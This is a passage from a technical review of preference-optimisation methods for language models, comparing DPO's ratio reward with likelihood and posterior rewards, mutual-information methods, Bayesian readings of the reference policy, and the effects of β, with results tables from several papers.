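Dialogue researchers used the same quantity long before DPO, to get rid of dull replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on film subtitles and found that its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", well ahead of "Twenty-five". They proposed choosing the reply with the highest value of

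log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

By Bayes' theorem, this equals (1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y), up to a constant, so λ interpolates between the posterior reward (λ = 0) and the likelihood reward (λ = 1).

Li and colleagues applied the criterion when choosing replies, not in training, and tried both forms. Subtracting a language model's score penalised fluent text along with dull text and led to ungrammatical replies, so they restricted the penalty to the first few words. For the other form, they generated a long list of candidates and reranked it with a second network trained to predict the message from the reply. On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the number of distinct word pairs, as a share of all words generated, from 10.7% to 27.0%. It also raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. Tuning for BLEU gave p(y|x) and p(x|y) roughly equal weight, which is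 evidence for combining them rather than using p(x|y) alone.

Noisy-channel models, an older approach in speech recognition and translation, choose the output that maximises log p(x|y) + log p(y). With exact probabilities, this selects the same output as the posterior. The sourdough answers score 20 − 60 = −40 and 2 − 32 = −30, so the generic one is chosen. The likelihood reward keeps only the first term, log p(x|y).

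Later dialogue work used mutual information to train models instead of to choose replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) used a score from a forward and a backward network as the reward. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) pointed out that the backward network can predict much the same message whatever the reply, and trained both networks together.

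*DialoGPT* (2019), which introduced a large pre-trained dialogue model, shows the risk of this reward most clearly. It reranked replies by p(x|y), the probability of the user's message given the reply, but reinforcement learning on the same quantity easily produced a model that repeated the message, since no reply identifies a message better than a copy of it. The likelihood-reward loss is less prone to this failure because the preference labels decide which response should score higher, and few pairs contain a copy of the instruction.

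The decoding version appears in *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which runs a language model with and without information about the user and scales the difference between the two sets of output probabilities, so a developer can turn personalisation up or down without training.

### Recent training methods

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) trained models to follow written principles without preference labels. One model writes principles and their opposites, which the method combines into short "constitutions". The model being trained answers each query under several constitutions, then scores every answer under every constitution. Training raises the score of each answer under its own constitution relative to the others. The denominator is an average under the current model, as Bayes' theorem requires, but over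 a handful of constitutions instead of all possible instructions.

After three rounds of training, Mistral 7B beat the base model on 66% of helpfulness queries and 77% of harmlessness queries, as judged by GPT-4 with a correction for length. Fränken and colleagues warn that over-optimising the objective can produce "gibberish". They kept the model close to its starting point by making few updates in the early rounds. A KL penalty did not help in their first tests.

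Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, kept DPO's loss and changed the data. Their method, MIPO, prefers a response that the starting model wrote for the given prompt over one that it wrote for a random prompt. The best way to tell the two apart is by their pointwise mutual information with the prompt under the starting model, log [p_ref(y|x) / p_ref(y)], so DPO's ratio reward learns to approximate this quantity.

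MIPO does favour specific answers. At β = 1, the optimal policy adds the mutual information to the starting log-probability, which brings the specific sourdough answer to −40 + 20 = −20 and the other to −30 + 2 = −28 before normalisation. The specific answer now leads by 8 instead of trailing by 10. The same formula pushes the policy in a different direction in the likelihood-reward loss because mutual information is there the reward that has to match people's preferences, whereas in MIPO it is the target that the ratio reward has to match.

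Nam and colleagues tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. MIPO improved personalisation by 3–16% over prompting, and by 51% for one small Qwen model. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, it gained 1–20% without any new data. The target comes entirely from the frozen starting model, and they suspect this is a strength, since a policy could inflate a measure based on its own changing outputs. They face the same difficulty as Liu and colleagues with the denominator, which Nam and colleagues approximate by sampling random prompts.

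*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives mutual information a smaller role. Its method, RMiPO, uses the response's average log-probability per token as the reward and requires the better response to lead by a target margin. The margin is 1.6 when the better response has no advantage in mutual information and shrinks towards 0.3 as that advantage grows. RMiPO estimates the denominator, p(y), by running the current policy without the prompt. This removes the frozen model and keeps the estimate up to date, but the probability of a response without a prompt is still not its average probability over prompts.

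On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMiPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.7% for SimPO, which uses the same reward with a fixed margin. Mutual information may explain only part of that lead. When Liao and colleagues confined the margin to between 1.0 and 1.2, which makes it almost fixed, RMiPO still scored 47.5%. The pattern was the same on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where RMiPO scored 38.1% with the full margin range and 36.9% with the narrow one, compared with 32.1% for SimPO.

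*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term "mutual information", but for a different quantity. It derives DPO from the mutual information between a response and its label as preferred or dispreferred, with the prompt held fixed. This quantity measures how well a response predicts the annotator's verdict. It does not involve p(x|y), and a generic answer can score highly on it if annotators like generic answers.

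## In what sense are these objectives Bayesian?

The posterior and likelihood rewards take their names from Bayes' theorem, applied to an instruction and a response. Researchers also call the KL-penalised objective, and sometimes DPO itself, Bayesian for unrelated reasons. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over something unknown, and updates it on evidence to give a posterior. Some researchers treat the response as the unknown and the reference policy as the prior, while others treat the policy as the unknown and the preference pairs as the evidence. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead start with both the reference policy and the desired policy, and ask what evidence would update the first to the second.

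The choice matters because each account implies something different about removing the reference policy, particularly as the number of pairs grows.

### A prior over responses

The optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective is p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence supplied by the reward. Maximising the objective brings the policy as close as possible to this posterior, a procedure called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference.

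One can sample from the same posterior by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability exp( (r − R)/β ), where R is the highest possible reward. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and β is 1. The procedure keeps every A but only 37% of the Bs and Cs, so A's share rises from 10% to 23%. Halving β squares the evidence term, as if the same observation had been made twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong.

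On this account, the three rewards differ only in their prior. The ratio reward uses the SFT model as its prior. The posterior reward uses a flat prior, the uniform reference policy implicit in Liu and colleagues' maximum entropy derivation. The likelihood reward uses p_LM(y), which does not depend on the instruction.

Korbak and colleagues justify the KL penalty by arguing that without it, the policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring response even if the reward were perfect. But an entropy bonus also prevents this collapse, so their argument supports using some prior, but not the SFT model in particular. They also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as β.

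Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with the posterior reward on UltraFeedback and estimated the entropy of the resulting policy. It rose from 464 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) at β = 0.02 to 696 at β = 0.2, compared with 375 for the reference policy. A flat prior would explain both the higher entropy and the rise with β. On a second dataset, Magpie-Pro, all four estimates again exceeded the reference policy's but didn't rise steadily with β. Longer responses also have more total entropy, and training with this reward tends to lengthen responses, so length may explain part of the result.

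### Is DPO a maximum a posteriori estimate?

If the unknown is the policy, the evidence is the set of recorded preferences. Their probability under a given policy is the preference likelihood, which has nothing to do with p(x|y). A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single most probable policy once prior and evidence are combined. It maximises

Σ log P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) + log p(policy)

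where the sum runs over the pairs. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this to DPO in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, a paper on training a strong model from a weaker model's attempts at a task. Their log-prior is −β KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref ) plus a constant, and they state that minimising the negative of the whole expression yields the DPO loss.

Minimising the DPO loss does not give a MAP estimate, because every term in the loss belongs to a preference pair and there is no separate term for the prior. With no pairs, a MAP estimate would be the reference policy, which is the most probable policy under the prior, whereas every policy would minimise the DPO loss equally well. Duplicating every pair in the dataset would double the weight of the evidence relative to the prior and move a MAP estimate further from the reference policy, but it would not change the DPO loss,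 which is averaged over pairs.

Ye and colleagues include the missing term in the loss for their own method, adding β KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref ) to the averaged preference loss. The MAP description therefore fits their method better than it fits DPO, though still imperfectly. The KL term has a fixed weight while the preference loss is averaged over pairs, which corresponds to a prior that grows stronger as the dataset grows. If the reward inside the sigmoid is DPO's ratio reward, the reference policy also enters the loss twice.

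DPO is a maximum-likelihood fit that looks for the policy under which the recorded preferences are most probable. The reference policy is part of the formula for that probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that DPO "folds the KL-control solution into the preference likelihood". Any maximum-likelihood fit can also be called a MAP estimate with a flat prior over policies, but then the reference policy isn't the prior.

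Other statistical derivations of DPO put the reference policy in the same place. *PIPA* (2025) shows that DPO amounts to assuming that worse responses follow the reference distribution. The algebra is short. Suppose one response in a pair came from the policy and the other from the reference policy, with even odds as to which. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that y_w is the one from the policy is

p_θ(y_w|x) p_ref(y_l|x) / [ p_θ(y_w|x) p_ref(y_l|x) + p_θ(y_l|x) p_ref(y_w|x) ]

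Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives DPO's preference probability at β = 1. The reference policy is then a fixed assumption about where bad responses come from, and it stays the same however much data there is. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the DPO loss in another way, from a Gaussian model in which the policy and the reference policy share an unknown parameter for each pair.

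### Adding prior knowledge explicitly: MaPPO

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, agree that DPO is a maximum-likelihood method and set out to turn it into a MAP method. Their prior knowledge comes from a separate reward model, which scores both responses. The gap between the scores, Δr, lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the worse response's term:

L_MaPPO = −log σ( β log [p_θ(y_w|x) / p_ref(y_w|x)] − Δr · β log [p_θ(y_l|x) / p_ref(y_l|x)] )

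When Δr = 1, the MaPPO loss is the same as the DPO loss. When the two responses are almost equally good, Δr is small and the loss does little to lower the probability of the worse one. Lan and colleagues wanted to stop DPO from reducing the probability of both responses in such pairs. Among held-out pairs with a gap of at most 0.1, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses in 75.9% of pairs after DPO and in 22.6% after MaPPO.

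The models were trained on UltraFeedback instructions, and each pair consisted of the best and worst of eight responses from the starting model. The scores below are for five of the seven models tested.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: start | DPO | MaPPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.4 | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.9 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
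| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.0 | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 35.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

MaPPO's advantage over DPO is smaller in direct comparisons. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, MaPPO beat DPO in 52.7% to 53.7% of cases on four Qwen models. Its win rate on the 7B model was 52.9% with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is compatible with a tie. Human raters preferred MaPPO's output from that model more often, on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts.

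Whether MaPPO is a MAP method is doubtful. Lan and colleagues obtain the loss by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probability by this factor, where r_w and r_l are the model's rewards for the two responses:

( exp(r_w) + exp(r_l) ) / ( exp(r_w) + exp(Δr · r_l) )

Lan and colleagues call MaPPO's discount a prior, but it depends on which response won, so nobody could specify it before seeing the labels. Each pair also adds its own factor, so the discount's influence never fades as data accumulate. They also describe the result as a dynamic weighting of pairs, which seems the better description. The discount creates a theoretical problem too. In DPO, β log Z(x) cancels, but multiplying one reward by Δr leaves a remainder of (1 − Δr) β log Z(x), which MaPPO omits.

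MaPPO's gains aren't evidence about the reference policy, though that doesn't make it less useful. The added knowledge comes from the reward model, and the same discount also helped two reference-free methods. On AlpacaEval 2 with the Qwen 7B model, it raised SimPO from 25.2 to 32.8 and CPO from 32.9 to 33.7.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use similar knowledge in ways that are easier to defend as Bayesian. Their method RDPO adds a rating r̂ to the reward in the KL-penalised objective, which makes the optimal policy proportional to

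p_ref(y|x) · exp( r̂(x, y)/β₁ ) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The first two factors together form a better-informed prior over responses, and β₁ controls how much weight the ratings get. A second method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the reward gap, so the ratings count as extra evidence. Averaged over three SFT models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO and ML-RDPO had the highest win rates against the starting model, ahead of MaPPO, DPO and SimPO. The comparison somewhat favours RDPO and ML-RDPO, because Viano and colleagues tuned the additional parameter in these two methods but ran most of the baselines at a standard β of 0.1.

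### What do the preferences measure?

Won and colleagues define the differential information distribution as the ratio p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x), rescaled to sum to one, where p* is now the policy that training should produce. Suppose that updating the reference policy on the fact that a response is safe gives p*. The distribution then gives each response its probability under a flat prior, given only that it is safe.

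They prove that the right reward depends on what the preferences express. If the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two responses in β log [p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)], only the ratio reward, up to a constant, leads to p*. If it depends on the difference in β log p*(y|x), the posterior reward is the right one. Put loosely, annotators may be judging how much a response's probability should change relative to the SFT model, or how probable the response should be in absolute terms.

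The first half of this is close to DPO's original derivation without the reinforcement learning. The new part is a condition under which data would have the required form, namely that the better responses come from the reference policy and the worse ones from another policy, p_l, such that p_ref/p_l is proportional to (p*/p_ref)^β. The step from p_l to the reference policy therefore has to resemble the step from the reference policy to the target, p*. This can hold only approximately in standard UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses.

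In a synthetic test built to satisfy the condition, DPO came closest to the target policy, ahead of SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and a variant called Cal-DPO. This confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence about real preferences. To test those, Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro with the ratio reward (DPO) and the posterior reward, at four values of β from 0.02 to 0.2. A separate reward model scored DPO's outputs higher. They conclude that these datasets encode the change from the reference policy rather than the target policy itself.

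The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. The posterior reward could have performed worse because of the imbalance that length creates at the start of training, regardless of what the labels express. Liu and colleagues also got their best results from this loss with a very large β, which may have been outside the range that Won and colleagues tested.

### Few, noisy or plentiful pairs

With plentiful data, a prior over policies would stop mattering, and training with or without the reference policy would give much the same result. A prior over responses doesn't fade, because β fixes its weight. In the earlier example, the ideal policies under the ratio and posterior rewards would still favour different responses after unlimited comparisons between A and B. DPO should behave as if it had a prior over responses, because the reference margin appears in every term of its loss. Won and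 colleagues' experiments are consistent with a lasting difference, and on their account more data would only make a wrong choice of reward more obvious. A neural network also may not reach p*, however many pairs it is trained on. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the equivalence between rewards and policies for tabular policies, which can adjust the probability of every response separately, whereas a neural network cannot.

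Label noise should increase the difference between the two rewards. Suppose people prefer the better response 90% of the time, but 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. The recorded preference drops to 74%, and the reward gap that fits it drops from 2.2 to about 1.0. Under the ratio reward, the ideal policy moves back towards the SFT model. Under the posterior reward, it moves towards giving both responses the same probability. If the labels were completely random, DPO's ideal policy would keep the SFT model's margin on every pair, while the posterior reward's ideal policy would remove it, even where the SFT model had favoured the better response. Viano and colleagues tested noise in the ratings but not in the preference labels. Swapping the ratings in up to 30% of the data hurt RDPO when it relied on them heavily and made almost no difference when it relied on them less.

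The reference policy is usually expected to matter most when there are few pairs. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) gives the standard reason, which is that the KL penalty keeps the policy from over-fitting a reward estimated from limited data. DPO probably gets less of this protection than its objective suggests, because the penalty becomes less effective when each pair has a single label. Viano and colleagues cite an error bound for DPO that shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs but grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The bound also depends on how well the data cover every policy the model could represent, not just the good ones. A penalty based on the χ² divergence, which punishes large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does, relaxes this coverage requirement. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting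 method as provably robust to over-optimisation, "unlike standard DPO". However, Viano and colleagues found that the χ² term could make their training numerically unstable.

Neither they nor Won and colleagues compared training with and without the reference policy while varying the number of preference pairs or the share of flipped labels, so their experiments don't test the predictions for small and noisy datasets.

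## Did the two alternative rewards match DPO's gains in the first direct test?

Neither alternative matched DPO in the first direct comparison of the three rewards, which Liu and colleagues released in July 2024 and published in the Findings of NAACL in April 2025. Both improved considerably on the SFT model, with the likelihood reward achieving about 70% of DPO's gain and the posterior reward about 61%. However, changing β or the training recipe can move DPO's own score by as much as its lead over the alternatives.

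### The experiment

Liu and colleagues started with Zephyr's SFT model and trained it on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for three epochs (passes over the data), in batches of 32. They saved a copy of the model every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. They otherwise followed the recipe of Tunstall and colleagues, who had kept the last copy.

The runs for all three rewards used the same data, recipe and form of loss, and differed only in the expression inside the sigmoid. None included length normalisation or a supervised loss on the better response, which practical reference-free methods add, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than a comparison of published methods would. The table shows results for each reward at its best-scoring β. The score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and ranking accuracy is the share of held-out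 pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher probability.

| Model | Best β | Score | Gain over SFT | Policy ranking accuracy | Average output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 7.57 | – | 0.435 | 205 |
| Ratio reward (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 8.68 | 0.605 | 359 |
| Likelihood reward | 0.01 | 13.63 | 6.06 | 0.602 | 389 |
| Posterior reward | 100 | 12.84 | 5.27 | 0.697 | 745 |

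The likelihood-reward model scores lower than the DPO model but otherwise closely resembles it, with the same best β, almost the same ranking accuracy and outputs only 8% longer. This similarity makes sense, since both rewards cancel most of the effect of length. The posterior-reward model, by contrast, produces outputs more than twice as long as DPO's. It has the highest ranking accuracy of the three models but the lowest score.

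### Better ranking, worse answers

The posterior reward's lead in ranking accuracy is partly true by definition, because its loss directly trains the model to give the better response a higher probability, whereas DPO's loss trains the ratio reward. DPO can lower its loss considerably without changing which response is more probable because, as *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* points out, the gradient on a pair weakens as soon as the policy margin exceeds the reference margin.

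DPO does better when each reward is used to rank the held-out pairs. The posterior reward is the log-probability multiplied by a constant, so it ranks pairs as the policy does and gets 69.7% of them right. DPO's ratio reward gets 75.1% right at the same β that gave the best score. The SFT model's preferences are right for only 43.5% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and DPO's reward subtracts them out.

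Neither kind of accuracy measures how well a policy writes answers. The responses in UltraFeedback come from other models, and a policy can learn to rank them correctly while getting worse at producing its own text. For example, DPO at β = 0.005 ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly by policy probability, but its score fell to 12.36. Both figures are about the same as those for the posterior reward.

Liu and colleagues print one answer from each model to a request for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The posterior-reward model adds a long list of toppings and ways to combine them, and Liu and colleagues call its output overly verbose. The likelihood-reward model's recipe is less detailed, with only flour, water and salt. The earlier sourdough calculation would predict a less specific answer, but one recipe is very little evidence. A more detailed recipe also isn't necessarily more accurate,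 since the DPO model's recipe gives "Cannoli", an Italian pastry, as another name for the bread.

### The end-of-sequence token

A model ends a response by producing an end-of-sequence token, so training that makes this token less probable leads to longer responses. Liu and colleagues looked at how DPO changed the probability of each token in the held-out data. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability on average, and it lost more at smaller values of β. Responses also generally became longer as β fell.

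Some changes were extreme. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. The KL penalty in DPO's objective applies to the whole response, and Liu and colleagues note that it does not effectively prevent such large changes to individual tokens. They suggest this is partly why DPO becomes unstable at small β.

Liu and colleagues then compared the probability that each trained model gives the end-of-sequence token after better and worse responses. DPO models distinguished between the two cases more clearly than posterior-reward models, even though the posterior-reward models gave the token more extreme probabilities. The researchers link this weaker distinction to the very long outputs and conclude that the reference policy helps to stabilise the model's behaviour. However, their figures are averages over models trained with different values of β, including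 badly tuned ones, so they may not describe the best model for each reward.

The length imbalance in the posterior-reward loss offers a more specific explanation. Pairs whose better response is longer dominate early training, and lowering the end-of-sequence probability helps with many of them at once. If this is right, the problem comes from summing log-probabilities over tokens, and a reward without a reference policy could avoid it. Meng and colleagues found evidence for this, as their reference-free models wrote shorter outputs and won much more often when the reward was an average over tokens instead of a sum.

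### How much does DPO's lead depend on β?

Liu and colleagues trained DPO models at five values of β from two starting points. The second was Tülu 2, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model given supervised fine-tuning on a different mixture of instructions.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: accuracy by reward | Mistral: accuracy by policy | Tülu 2: score | Tülu 2: accuracy by reward | Tülu 2: accuracy by policy |
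|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | – | 0.435 | 8.50 | – | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.718 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.773 | 0.462 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.778 | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.746 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.766 | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.766 | 0.704 | degenerate | 0.750 | 0.680 |

On Mistral, DPO beats the likelihood reward's best score of 13.63 at three of the five β values. It falls short at β = 0.05, where it scores 13.29, and at β = 0.005, where its 12.36 is also below the posterior reward's best. At β = 0.1, the value that Zephyr and Tülu 2 used, DPO leads the likelihood reward by only 0.4 points. Anyone who tuned the alternatives but kept that default for DPO would have concluded that the likelihood reward performs about as well as DPO.

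The best β is also close to values that harm the model. On Tülu 2, the best value is 0.02. At 0.01 the score falls below the SFT model's, and at 0.005 the model degenerates. The score of the smaller Qwen2 1.5B rose from 4.82 to 5.89 at β = 0.02, but the model degenerated at 0.001.

An untuned DPO baseline made ORPO, a method without a reference policy, look better than DPO in an earlier comparison. ORPO scores 14.7 on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, while the original Zephyr model, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, scores 13.42. Liu and colleagues obtained 14.03 with DPO at the same β. But DPO at β = 0.01 or 0.02 beats ORPO by more than a point.

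The same doubt applies to the two alternative rewards. Liu and colleagues report only the best score for each, so it is unclear how many values of β they tried or whether a finer search would have found a better score. They describe tuning only β, but a learning rate that suits DPO may not suit a loss that weights the pairs so differently.

The other training settings matter too. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained the same SFT model with DPO on the same dataset, also at β = 0.01, but for one epoch instead of three and in batches of 128. Their DPO models averaged 20.6, compared with the 16.25 above. Some of that difference must come from how they generated or judged the answers, because the unchanged SFT model also scored higher in their tests, 9.5 instead of 7.57. But DPO still gained more over the SFT model with their settings, 11.1 points instead of 8.7. That 2.4-point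 difference is almost as large as DPO's lead over the likelihood reward.

### β also changes the size of the training steps

The usual account treats β as the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it has another effect in practice. Write Δ for the policy margin minus the reference margin. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is

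−β · σ(−βΔ)

The β inside the sigmoid determines how wide a pair's gap must be before the pair has little effect on the gradient. The β in front multiplies the whole gradient, so with plain gradient descent, a smaller β shrinks the steps just as a lower learning rate would.

Kruzhilov models training as stopping on a pair when the slope becomes smaller than some tolerance τ, which stands for noise and the limited length of the run. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the gap at which training stops:

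Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

If β is below 2τ, the slope starts below the tolerance and the policy hardly moves. The gap is widest at β ≈ 4.6τ and narrows again above that. Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain gradient descent showed the same pattern. The per-token KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.04 at β = 0.0005 to 1.00 at β = 0.0025, then fell to 0.01 at β = 0.3. If β only controlled the pull towards the reference policy, the divergence would have been largest at the smallest β.

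The entanglement also makes the DPO loss a poor guide for choosing β, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov trained one set of models at β = 0.01 and another at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their held-out losses differed by at most 0.005 from the first epoch on, but the models at β = 0.01 had moved about three times as far from the reference policy. Their length-controlled win rate, judged by a Qwen model, was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the models at β = 0.02. Liu and colleagues used held-out loss only to choose between checkpoints from the same run, where the comparison is sound because β is constant. They chose β using the same AlpacaEval 2 scores that they report as results. Reporting the best of several noisy scores somewhat overstates a reward's performance, and the bias is larger for a reward that received more attempts.

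Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The factor β appears in both the gradient and the divisor, so it cancels unless β is tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of a typical run on UltraFeedback, β has an important effect on step size only below about one in a million, so the effect should be negligible in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. If Liu and colleagues used an optimiser of this kind, their results at different values of β mostly reflect how far the loss pushes each pair apart. The degeneration at β = 0.005 is consistent with this.

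### Why did the posterior reward need β = 100?

The best β for the posterior reward was 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the higher entropy. A simpler explanation, raised earlier, is that the loss at large β stops training the model on each pair once the policy ranks it correctly.

That behaviour is a property of max(0, −policy margin), the limit of the loss divided by β. This limit matters in real training because, according to Kruzhilov's analysis, Adam should cancel the factor β in front of the gradient and so behave almost as if it were minimising the divided loss.

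At β = 100 the posterior-reward loss is very close to this limit. A pair has a weight of 0.993 if the policy favours the worse response by 0.05 units of log-probability, and 0.007 if it favours the better response by 0.05. Real margins are usually far larger. If they had the standard deviation of 46.7 that Yang and colleagues measured for a Llama 3 model, fewer than one pair in a thousand would fall between those two points, and the rest would have almost full weight or almost none.

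The ranking accuracies roughly indicate how many pairs are active. The SFT model ranks 43.5% of held-out pairs correctly, so about 56% of pairs are active when training at β = 100 starts. The final model ranks 69.7% correctly, which leaves about 30% active. The share is probably lower for the training pairs, because the model was trained on them.

A small β has the opposite effect. At β = 0.01, a pair keeps a weight above 0.1 until the policy favours the better response by 220 units of log-probability. The loss therefore keeps raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other long after the model ranks the pair correctly. This is close to the unweighted update that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. A very large β may protect the model simply by ending training on each pair early.

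DPO cannot use the same protection when the SFT model is its reference policy. Every pair then starts at Δ = 0, so at β = 100 a pair would almost stop contributing to the gradient once Δ reached a few hundredths, and the policy would barely change. Without a reference margin, the wrongly ranked pairs start tens of units below zero, so the policy can learn a lot from them before they stop contributing. The two best values of β are therefore weak evidence of how strongly each reward needs regularising.

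Taken literally, the entropy explanation also predicts a model that writes text close to the random text described earlier. At β = 100, a reward gap large enough for a 90% preference makes the better response only 2% more probable than the worse one under the optimal policy. The actual model writes a well-organised flatbread recipe, so it is far from this optimum. Entropy might still play some part, since the model's outputs are very long and longer outputs have more total entropy, but the length imbalance also predicts long outputs.

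Training directly on max(0, −policy margin), which has no β and therefore no entropy weight, could separate the two explanations. If the result matched the model trained at β = 100, the entropy bonus would have made no difference. Comparing the scores at β = 1 and β = 10 would also help, because the loss is already close to its limit for most pairs at both values, while the entropy weight differs by a factor of 10. Liu and colleagues report neither test.

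At β = 0.01, a reference margin of 46.7 changes a pair's starting weight only from 0.50 to 0.39 or 0.61. If margins on the UltraFeedback pairs are of that size, the posterior-reward and DPO losses should begin training in nearly the same way, and the posterior reward should do reasonably well at DPO's best β. But it did better at β = 100, which suggests either that the margins are larger on these pairs, whose responses differ in length and come from many models, or that small differences in weight accumulate over three epochs. The unpublished scores would also settle this question.

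### What if the reference policy is a stronger model?

Another option is to keep the reference policy but use a better model for it than the SFT model. Liu and colleagues tried Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. In another run, they used their own best DPO model as the reference policy. Training always started from the SFT model.

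Both alternative rewards amount to DPO with an unusual reference policy, so all the Mistral results differ only in reference policy and β and can be compared directly.

| Reference policy | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1 | 20.25 |
| SFT model after DPO | 1 | 16.75 |
| SFT model (standard DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.01 | 15.37 |
| SFT model without the instruction (likelihood reward) | 0.01 | 13.63 |
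| Uniform (posterior reward) | 100 | 12.84 |

Using the related Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference policy raised the score by four points over standard DPO, more than standard DPO's lead over either alternative reward. Using the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave no gain. When training started from Tülu 2 instead, the Llama reference raised the score to 11.17, compared with 10.46 for standard DPO. But with the Mistral reference, the best score was 7.85, below the SFT model's 8.50, and training degenerated at three of the five values of β.

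Liu and colleagues propose that a stronger reference policy helps only if it resembles the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2. Liu and colleagues call for better ways to measure this resemblance, since the KL divergence between two language models is hard to estimate. The resemblance can't depend on a shared tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, because Tülu 2 and Llama 3 use different ones. The evidence for the proposal is thin, because it comes from four combinations of models and one of the two gains is only 0.7 points.

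The large β in the successful run may explain how the stronger model helps. With a different model as the reference policy, Δ no longer starts at zero. At β = 1, the loss trains mainly on pairs where the policy margin is below the reference margin, and its effect weakens once the policy margin catches up. The reference policy therefore sets a target for each pair, and a good instruction-following model presumably sets better targets than the SFT model does. On this reading, the posterior reward performs worst because it sets the same target, zero, for every pair regardless of length or content. The trained policy's score of 20.25 is also just below the reference model's 20.55, which would fit a policy learning to imitate the reference margins. Someone who already has the stronger model might therefore have little reason to train the weaker one this way.

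### How reliable is the order of the three rewards?

The three-way comparison used one starting model and one training run for each setting. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a similar DPO-trained Mistral model has a standard deviation of 1.25 points due to the limited number of test instructions. Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.7 points across five DPO runs with different random seeds. If these figures apply here and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

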